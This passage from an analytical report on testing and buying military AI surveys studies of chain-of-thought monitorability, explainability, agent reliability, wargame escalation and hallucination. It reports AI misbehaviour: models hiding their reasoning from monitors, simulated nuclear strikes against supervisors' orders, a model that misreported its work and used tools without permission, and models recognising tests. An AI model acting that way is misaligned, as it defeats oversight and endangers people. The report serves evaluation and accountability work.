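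AISI came to a similar conclusion a few weeks later from its tests of new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models open to monitoring are weakening, some faster than expected. These results show that a clean-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier, though tests that instruct models to leave things out do not show how often they do so unprompted. AISI adds that no other method can fully replace chain-of-thought monitoring yet.

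Written reasoning is still worth storing because it can contain a misread coordinate or a false assumption that an investigator can check against the original documents. A vendor can promise to keep all of this reasoning but cannot promise that it includes everything that influenced the answer.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

DARPA ran the largest military effort to explain the output of AI models. It planned the program in 2015 and ran the research for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). In a briefing to industry, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) said that users should end up knowing why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails and when to trust it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote that the aim was for users to understand and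 "appropriately" trust the models. Appropriate trust falls when the system is wrong, so a rise in trust does not by itself show that an explanation worked.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to slides presented to the National Academies in July 2021. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, Gunning and colleagues report that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of interpreting explanations could make people do worse. One team compared four combinations of heat maps and other explanations and found that none was clearly best.

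*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. Participants could choose when to use an AI and when to do the task themselves, and they began with "impressively wrong" ideas about the AI. After receiving explanations, they were better at judging when it would do well or badly, and the combined results of person and AI improved. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. The participants learned the conditions in which the AI fails, which a commander could also learn from a table of failure rates by terrain and time of day.

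Researchers often measure outcomes that are easier to assess than whether explanations improve decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes understanding, trust, satisfaction and performance on the task. A vendor could truthfully report that 90% of operators found the explanations helpful even if the operators' decisions had not improved.

Several experiments suggest that they may even get worse:

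- In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong.
- Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants, some of whom could see the inner workings of a simple model. They were better at predicting its output if it used few features, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.
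- *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites a study in which the order in which people met the system's right and wrong answers affected their understanding and performance more than the explanations did.

The second of these results counts against readable models as well as against heat maps.

Suppose a heat map has this effect on the operator in the earlier example, whose approvals led to strikes on about 94 launchers and 100 other vehicles. If the operator now approves 98% of the launchers instead of 95%, and 20% of the false flags instead of 10%, the strikes hit about 97 launchers and 200 other vehicles. The map would lead to strikes on three more launchers and 100 more vehicles that were not launchers, and the operator might well report feeling more confident.

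Explanations can also make people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer much quicker to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports this result from five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. When a detector flags an object as a launcher, this favours an explanation that points to independent evidence, such as last week's image of the same spot beside today's, over one that highlights pixels. The operator can then see in seconds whether the object has moved, without having to trust the detector's explanation of its own output.

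None of these participants was a soldier in combat, so the Pentagon would need its own trials, which are not hard to design. Testers would show the explanation to only half the operators, give all of them the same mix of right and wrong flags at a realistic pace, and count wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections.

### Whether high-stakes systems need to be explainable

Rudin would keep opaque models out of such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be an equally good model, and nobody would need the opaque one. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is a list of three rules, using age, sex and the number of earlier offences,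 that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that can draw on more than 130 factors.

That example uses a short table of facts about each person, and a few of those facts carry most of the information. Some military software uses similar data. A program that ranks targets for review by the age of the record and the distance to the nearest school does not need a neural network, so the Pentagon could reasonably insist on rules that a lawyer can read. Finding launchers in images does require a trained network, so banning opaque models for that task would leave it to people, whose failure rate may be higher.

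The philosopher Alex John London ranks accuracy above explainability. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it works, and that treatments backed by convincing theories have harmed patients. On this view, patients are safer with a well-tested system that nobody can explain than with a less accurate one that everybody understands. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Urged to Do More Against Biased Artificial Intelligence*, London also called it "real problematic" to treat explainability as a cure for every kind of bias. An explanation can reveal that a detector relies on concrete pads, but it does not correct the detector.

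London's argument requires testing a system in the conditions where it will be used. A drug trial can recruit patients much like those who will later take the drug, but no one can collect images of launchers from the next war. The detector that relied on pads would keep passing tests on images with pads, but an engineer who found that shortcut could predict that it would fail on sand without testing it there. Explanation methods are therefore most useful where testing is weakest, because they help engineers decide what to test next. They are a poor substitute for testing, because plausible heat maps often have little to do with the model.

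There is also a case for openness apart from accuracy. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it, because accountability depends on that ability. After a wrongful strike, a court or a commander has to establish who knew what. Much of the evidence for this comes from ordinary records of inputs, versions and approvals, which a vendor can provide even for an opaque model.

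### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers work with opaque AI systems as handlers work with military dogs. Armies have long used dogs even though no one can inspect a dog's mind, because a handler who has trained with a dog knows when it is likely to misbehave. Soldiers would similarly take part in an AI system's training, see which mistakes it makes and try to trick it. In the field they would decide when to use it and be responsible for the result, and afterwards they would help technicians work out what went wrong.

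Wood thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well. But they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts, and a system that gives bad explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Wood leaves the question of which effect is stronger to research on real teams.

Unlike a heat map, the proposal gives the operator first-hand experience of failure. It also names a responsible person. Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits, since a fault in networked software, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread to every machine that runs it. Soldiers may also grow too fond of a system they should be willing to lose. Wood cites the story of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

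A more serious difficulty is that familiarity takes time and works best on common failures. A handler who has watched a detector process 100 launchers has only about a 10% chance of having seen a failure that occurs once in 1,000. A dog stays much the same for years, but a vendor may update its detector every month, and a handler's feel for version 4.2 may be wrong for version 4.3. Handlers would have to spend part of each month relearning the system, using measured failure rates to correct their impressions.

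Wood writes that a buyer can't simply purchase a finished AI and expect to use it responsibly, just as someone can't simply purchase a trained dog and expect it to obey. Vendors would therefore have to let soldiers see the training data and the errors the model made during training, but companies that treat both as trade secrets may refuse.

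## Judging language models and agents

A soldier can learn how a launcher detector behaves because it only scores images. A language model accepts any text, and an agent built on one can also act. Suppose a headquarters uses an agent to plan a fuel delivery to a forward base. The agent receives an order in plain English, searches intelligence reports, queries a route planner and a weather service, and writes a plan.

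Testers can check an image against a correct label, such as "launcher" or "lorry", but a plan has no single correct answer. Two good officers might choose different roads, and a plan that reads well may depend on a bridge that no longer stands. Testers also cannot list the inputs in advance, because the agent's own searches determine much of what it reads. If the headquarters connects a new database, the agent can do new things even though its weights have not changed. Each action also depends on earlier text, including earlier mistakes, so testers who try step 80 from a clean start learn little about how it will go in a real task.

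In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence current tests can justify for such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

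| What testers assume | Why it may not hold for an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and try a sample of each | The agent assembles its own sequences of actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| They can specify the inputs | The agent's searches determine much of what it reads |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | Tools, data sources and further agents can join after the tests |
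| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences carry over into later steps, and memory carries over into later runs |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent splits a goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes |
| Tested parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass one another free text whose content nobody specified |
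| A person can supervise the system | The agent may produce more decisions than one person can follow, and faster |

In one scenario, an agent proposes two changes. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second takes away the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both changes count as "reassign one unit", so a tester who samples one case from that class might see only the harmless one. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over inherits the agent's guesses along with the sensor reports and cannot tell them apart. This does not trigger a new test, because the software has not changed.

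Richard and colleagues infer these problems from how agents work. They did not test a military agent, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The Pentagon could also make several of the assumptions hold again by restricting the agent. An agent with a fixed list of tools, a fixed set of documents and an empty memory at the start of each task would be much easier to test. It would also be less useful, because the agent was bought to carry information about the situation from one watch to the next.

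### Narrower claims

Nobody can yet show that such an agent is reliable in general, so Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims. The first is that the agent is fit for one role within stated limits. The planning agent, for example, could be limited to using listed sources to propose fuel convoys in one country, without sending orders. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads and weather a car can handle. Richard and colleagues concede that war is harder to describe in advance than traffic.

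A second claim concerns how the agent reaches its answer. The agent may recommend the right road after inventing a report about a bridge, and a tester who marks only the final plan would miss this. Some checks are simple rules, such as "the log shows a query to the bridge database before any route". Others need judgement, and developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge to read the logs. These judges need testing too. In the first benchmark with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for exploring and sorting logs, but not for certification.

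The third claim is that software blocks forbidden actions before the agent can carry them out, as a runtime monitor does for a drone. For example, ordinary code can enforce the rule that no message leaves the headquarters without a named officer's approval, whatever the model writes.

To detect changes in an agent's behaviour over time, testers first run the same tasks repeatedly under identical conditions to measure normal variation, because otherwise they cannot tell a real change from noise. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, feed it a sample of live requests and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. If their answers differ, engineers can replay a recorded run and change one stored memory at a time to find the cause. Correcting the cause is harder. When an intelligence officer withdraws a report, every summary, plan and copy that depends on it has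 to change as well, and current systems often fail at this once information has spread among several agents.

The last four claims concern teams of agents. If one agent plans supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, each plan may be sound on its own but assume a different date. Testers can plant a known error in one agent's message and track how far it spreads. They should also attack the whole team, because agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

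Some of this evidence can come only from use in the field, so Richard and colleagues want each approval to have an expiry condition and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Many of the methods are still in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command posts. Blocking rules are the most mature of the ten methods, and a vendor could promise them today. Most of the others would let a buyer measure an agent's behaviour but would not by themselves make it good. The largest gap is still in testing the human supervisor, since testers would have to know how the agent normally behaves before they could judge whether an officer trusts it too much.

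### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that a task takes 50 steps and that a single wrong step ruins it. If the errors are independent, the agent completes about 61% of its tasks (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time (0.99^(1/50)), which allows one error in roughly 5,000 steps.

The errors may not be independent, in which case the average accuracy per step is a much weaker guide to how many tasks an agent will complete. With an average of 99% per step, an agent could complete anywhere from 50% to 99% of its 50-step tasks. It completes 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks, perhaps because it misread the order at the start and then got every step wrong. If no task contains more than one error, each of the 50 steps spoils a different 1% of tasks, and the completion rate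 falls to 50%. A buyer can find the actual rate only by testing whole tasks. By the formula for failure-free tests, 299 completed tasks in a row would support a claim of 99% completion.

The tester also has to clear the agent's memory between those 299 runs, because a false note saved in one run could affect all the later ones.

Agents can also correct their own errors. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and catches 90% of its errors before they do harm, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the agent completes about 95% of its 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of those tasks, it would have to catch 98% of its errors. Correction helps explain how agents finish programming jobs that take hundreds of steps. Without it, the same agent would complete only 5% of 300-step tasks.

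Programming suits self-correction because faulty code often crashes or fails a test, which gives the model an error message. A wrong grid reference in a fuel plan produces no such message. The route planner returns a valid route to the wrong place, and the agent builds the rest of the plan on it. Some actions are also hard to reverse, such as sending orders to a convoy. Success in programming is therefore weak evidence about military planning, unless the planning software can detect errors as reliably as software tests do.

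### Reliability apart from accuracy

Average accuracy hides differences that matter to a commander. Suppose one agent completes the same 80 of 100 tasks every time, while another completes each of the 100 tasks in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a consistency score, which for each task is

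(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The first agent scores 1 on every task, including those it always fails, and the second scores 0.36.

A staff can learn which 20 tasks the first agent fails and keep those for people, whereas the second agent may fail at any task on any day. But the second agent is better if somebody can easily recognise a good result, because five independent attempts at a task will include at least one success 99.97% of the time. This again favours programming over planning, since good results are easier to recognise in programming.

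Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks involving web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight booking. The team ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and in a further test made tools fail with 20% probability.

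Accuracy rose far more over those two years than reliability did. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were more sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning the same, though the newest models did modestly better. Recent models also broke task rules much less often.

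These are civilian tasks, with one agent design for each set, and the study does not include models released in the second half of 2026. Such scores also count failures without measuring the damage they cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so testers need to examine everything an agent did as well as the result. Two agents could both score 99% even if one fails the remaining 1% of tasks by giving up, which is a nuisance, and the other fails them by deleting the target database, which makes it unfit for service.

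### The same crisis, different advice

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five language models a simulated confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked them to advise the president in their own words. Each model answered 20 times in each of 20 simulations. A program compared every pair of answers and scored the difference, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial on other texts, swapping words for synonyms scored 0.08 on average, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a difference in meaning.

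All five models gave answers that differed in meaning, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. Even at temperature zero, rewording the prompt could change the advice more than random sampling did. The models, all long out of date, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A larger study from August 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25%. On 24% of the questions a model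 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others.

The 43% figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because all five answers had to match. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row in only 44% of cases. The study didn't compare the results with human advisers, who might not do better. But an officer who asks once sees one confident answer, with no sign that the next run might produce a different recommendation. Asking several times and showing how the answers vary would be a simple remedy.

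A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, though only in 1.9% of its answers. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the adviser worked for North Korea, compared with 10% when it worked for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Their partner in the study, Scale AI, has an interest in the subject because it sells AI to the Pentagon, but the scenarios and answers are public, so anyone can check them.

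### Civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured legal risk more directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions, choosing targets over several turns. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses. Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties from each attack.

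All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty estimate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with one question per scenario could not have shown this rise, which is a good reason to test over the length of a real task.

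The three models were ordinary commercial versions, now old, without military training or instructions, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how an adapted product would behave. The method is more useful to a buyer than the scores because it turns "complies with the law of war" into something a tester can count. A vendor could promise that, in 300 agreed simulations, its planning agent will never propose an attack on an object marked as civilian, but that promise would not cover unmarked civilian objects, such as the school in Minab.

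### Escalation in wargames

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of fictional nations. All five escalated, and most at least occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini. In some runs, a model launched a simulated nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

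In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn of the 21 games, each model stated an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

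GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in 320 simpler games with four models. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games, in 42.5% when the players could communicate, and in all 80 games in which they knew that play would end after ten rounds. Game theorists would expect this, since players have no future cooperation to protect in a round they know is the last.

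GPT-5.2 also took part in the study by Jensen and colleagues, where every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance per turn gives a 28% chance of at least one nuclear choice over 16 turns. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played to win against an opponent, and the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with such a replacement. Both studies' results depend on the set-up as well as the model, so a vendor who quotes either should say exactly what the model was asked to do.

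The newest models in these crisis studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No known published wargame has used GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries, so whether they escalate less is unknown, and the results so far give no reason to assume they do. A buyer would still have to test the finished product, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its advice as much as a new model does.

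### False answers and abstaining

Language models sometimes make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some false answers are unavoidable for a model that always answers. Many facts, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn from examples. A model cannot work out the load limit of a particular bridge from the limits of others, so if its training text never mentioned that bridge, it can only guess.

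Statisticians can estimate how many facts a sample has missed by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. On this basis, if a fifth of the facts of some kind appear only once in the training text, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of questions about facts of that kind wrong. This minimum error rate does not apply to a model that can decline to answer. A program that looks up a bridge's load limit in a database, and replies "I don't know" if the bridge isn't listed, never invents a limit, although the database may be out of date.

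Kalai and colleagues attribute models' frequent guessing to the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If the penalty is nine points and a model is 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer. The break-even point is 90%, and a buyer can move it by changing the penalty.

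OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on a set of hard factual questions. The o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Abstaining more often removed about two thirds of the errors and few of the correct answers. But more than half of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini did give were wrong, so a low error rate over all questions can be misleading.

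Abstaining lowers a model's error rate only if the model is more likely to decline the questions it would get wrong. If a model that would get 80 of 100 questions right declines 30 at random, it will give about 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so a fifth of its answers will still be wrong. If a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but gives an officer no way to pick out the bad answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matched their success rate more closely than earlier models' did. On the research tasks, though, it had not become better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it had become worse.

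A vendor could promise that at most 2% of the load limits the planning agent states are wrong and that the agent declines at most 20% of answerable questions. The second requirement is necessary because an agent that declined every question would meet the first.

### What developers found in their own models

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI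 confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Both faults would be serious in a military headquarters. An agent that exceeds its authority can send an order nobody approved, and one that misreports its actions makes the record unreliable for an investigator. The case is good evidence that a developer's tests can stop a release. It is also evidence that newer models are not always safer, which matters to a department that wants new models within 30 days. OpenAI gave no failure rates or pass mark in these reports, so a buyer cannot tell by how much the model failed, or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed.

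Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning if they see enough of the evidence. In March, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In October it reviewed part of a later Anthropic report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low".

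METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

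The review covers catastrophes, not everyday errors, so it doesn't show how often a planning agent picks the wrong road. It still matters to a buyer because safety that depends on what a model cannot do lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and the Pentagon is asking for one. The two developers deserve some credit, since one published a report that outsiders could criticise and the other explained why it had withdrawn a product.

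### When a model recognises a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises a test could behave differently, although recognition does not by itself change behaviour. Test scenarios tend to be tidy, with invented countries, round numbers and an obvious temptation, and models can pick up on these cues. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one random record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. METR's review in March raised the concern that such awareness could weaken Anthropic's alignment tests, according to the automated news digest PulseAugur.

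More tests of the same kind would not help if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because 299 clean runs would be evidence only about runs that look like tests. Wargames could overstate or understate how aggressive a model would be in real use. It might launch missiles because it treats the scenario as a game, or hold back because it treats the scenario as a safety test.

Testers can make the cues harder to find by building tests from real requests, including their typing errors and irrelevant attachments. They can also add obvious signs of a test to half of the runs and see whether the agent behaves differently. A more direct method, as with a new version of the detector, is to run the agent on live requests for a month while officers make the real plans without it. Testers could then compare its plans with the officers' decisions and with what happened on the road.

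## What a vendor can sign and who bears the remaining risk

Comparing an agent's plans with officers' decisions for a month produces hundreds of results, and a detector's tests and proofs add more. Someone has to show how this evidence supports a decision to use the system. Engineers set out that argument in an assurance case, which links a claim about the system to the evidence for it so that another person can look for weak steps.

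### An assurance case for the launcher detector

Suppose the Pentagon wants version 4.2 of the detector to flag possible launchers for analysts over open desert. The main claim is that the detector is acceptable for this use, and it depends on four narrower claims:

- The detector finds at least 99% of launchers and wrongly flags at most 1% of other vehicles. The evidence is a test on images that the vendor has not seen.
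- Those images resemble the ones the drones will take. The evidence is a comparison with the terrain, light and heights in the flight plans.
- Analysts reject most of the wrong flags. The evidence is a trial at the pace they will face in war.
- The drones run the tested version. The evidence is a checksum, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight does.

The author must also list the reasons each step might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. If every launcher in the test stood on a concrete pad, the second claim is doubtful even if the test score was high. Engineers can address that doubt with new images of launchers on sand, or record it as unresolved for the official who accepts the residual risk.

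Small doubts about individual claims can add up to serious doubt about the whole case. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true may be as low as 80%. With ten such claims, it may be as low as 50%.

The case should also list the events that would require reopening it. For the detector, these would include retraining, a new camera, a move to another region, a report that the enemy has started using netting, and more errors in service than the claim allows. Without such a list, officials may still rely in November on a signature from March, even though the model's weights and the enemy's tactics have changed since then.

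Britain's armed forces have used such documents for decades. Their Defence Standard 00-56 calls for a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for a given use in a given environment. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, which cover a system's whole life and make named senior officers responsible for it.

The best-known failure of the method was also British. In September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. BAE Systems, which prepared much of the actual safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of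 service must be safe. A reviewer of an AI vendor's safety case should therefore be independent of both the vendor and the project, and should look for reasons the safety argument could be wrong instead of checking that every section is filled in.

AI companies have begun to write safety cases too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes evidence-based safety arguments and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before release. These cases concern the model, and OpenAI decides whether they are good enough. The Pentagon could use some of the evidence, but it would still need its own case for each use, such as planning fuel convoys.

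### The claim in writing

The table sets a sales promise beside a claim that the detector's vendor could sign.

| Term | The "risk-free" version | The version a vendor can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Our detector" | Version 4.2, identified by checksum, on a named chip and software version |
| Use | "Any mission" | Flagging possible launchers for an analyst who has other evidence |
| Conditions | "All conditions" | Daylight, open desert, camera X, 1,000 to 3,000 metres, launcher types on an agreed list |
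| Failure rate | "Risk-free" | Misses at most 1% of launchers and wrongly flags at most 1% of other vehicles |
| Confidence | "Proven" | 95% for each rate, from one attempt at a government test with 628 launchers and 628 other vehicles, and at most two errors in each group |
| Predictability | "Fully predictable" | The same image always gets the same score on the named chip and software |
| Explanation | "Explains every decision" | The system stores each image, score, software version and operator's decision for five years |
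| Exclusions | None | Night, snow, netting, decoys, deliberate tampering, unlisted launcher types, and whether a target is lawful |
| Expiry | None | After 12 months, or at once if the weights, the camera or the region changes |
| Remedy | None | The vendor repairs and retests at its own expense, or refunds the year's fee |

For a commander, the exclusions are the weakest part of the guarantee a vendor can sign. An enemy who learns about the detector will hang up netting, and the guarantee will no longer apply. The Pentagon can pay for tests under netting and add the resulting rate to the guarantee, though that rate may be much worse than 1%. The last exclusion will remain, because no test of the detector can establish that a target is lawful. Officials therefore have to know the exclusions as well as the rate before they accept the risk the vendor leaves to them.

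### Acceptance tests, warranties and indemnities

A written claim matters only if the buyer has a remedy when the detector falls short. An acceptance test lets the buyer reject a product before paying for it. Under the usual clause in American fixed-price supply contracts, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud, or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A detector that misses one launcher in 100 is not defective if the contract allows that rate. Its reliance on concrete pads might count as a hidden defect, but no court is known to have ruled on this, so the parties should settle it in the contract.

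A warranty extends the promise beyond acceptance, and it needs a rule for distinguishing a breach from chance. Suppose the vendor must pay if analysts check 500 launchers in service and find that the detector missed ten or more. A detector that misses exactly the promised 1% would miss five on average and reach ten only about 3% of the time, so a vendor that kept its promise would rarely have to pay. A detector that misses 3% would reach ten about 93% of the time. But if the detector misses 2%, twice the promised rate, the vendor would avoid paying almost half the time. A larger audit would catch more of these cases, but audits are expensive because analysts have to find the launchers that the detector overlooked.

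The usual remedy is repair, replacement or a refund. The government's standard terms for commercial products have long exempted vendors from liability for losses that result from a defect in an accepted item, unless the vendor expressly warrants otherwise. If the detector misses a launcher that then destroys a fuel depot, the Pentagon might get a better detector for free, but it would have to pay for the depot.

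An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. A detector company could promise to pay for every wrongful death, but a few bad strikes might bankrupt it, and insurers commonly exclude losses from war. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, also lets the Pentagon indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous" risks.

Vendors face the harshest penalties for lying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses plus fines. In the invented case of the drone-detecting radar, the manufacturer whose employee manipulated the accuracy figure could be sued under the Act in the United States. It is much harder to prove that a vendor lied by calling its product "trusted AI", so buyers have a reason to insist on numbers even though a careful vendor may prefer slogans.

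Many AI deals fall outside the standard clauses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes "other transaction agreements", which the ordinary federal purchasing rules do not govern. The Pentagon used them in July 2025 for deals of up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements can attract companies that avoid government work, but GAO had earlier found that they may reduce accountability and transparency. A buyer that wants a warranty in such an agreement has to negotiate one.

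### When the injured sue

In 1983 David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter, survived a crash off Virginia Beach but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. American courts generally do not allow service members or their families to sue the government for injuries on duty, so the manufacturer was the obvious defendant.

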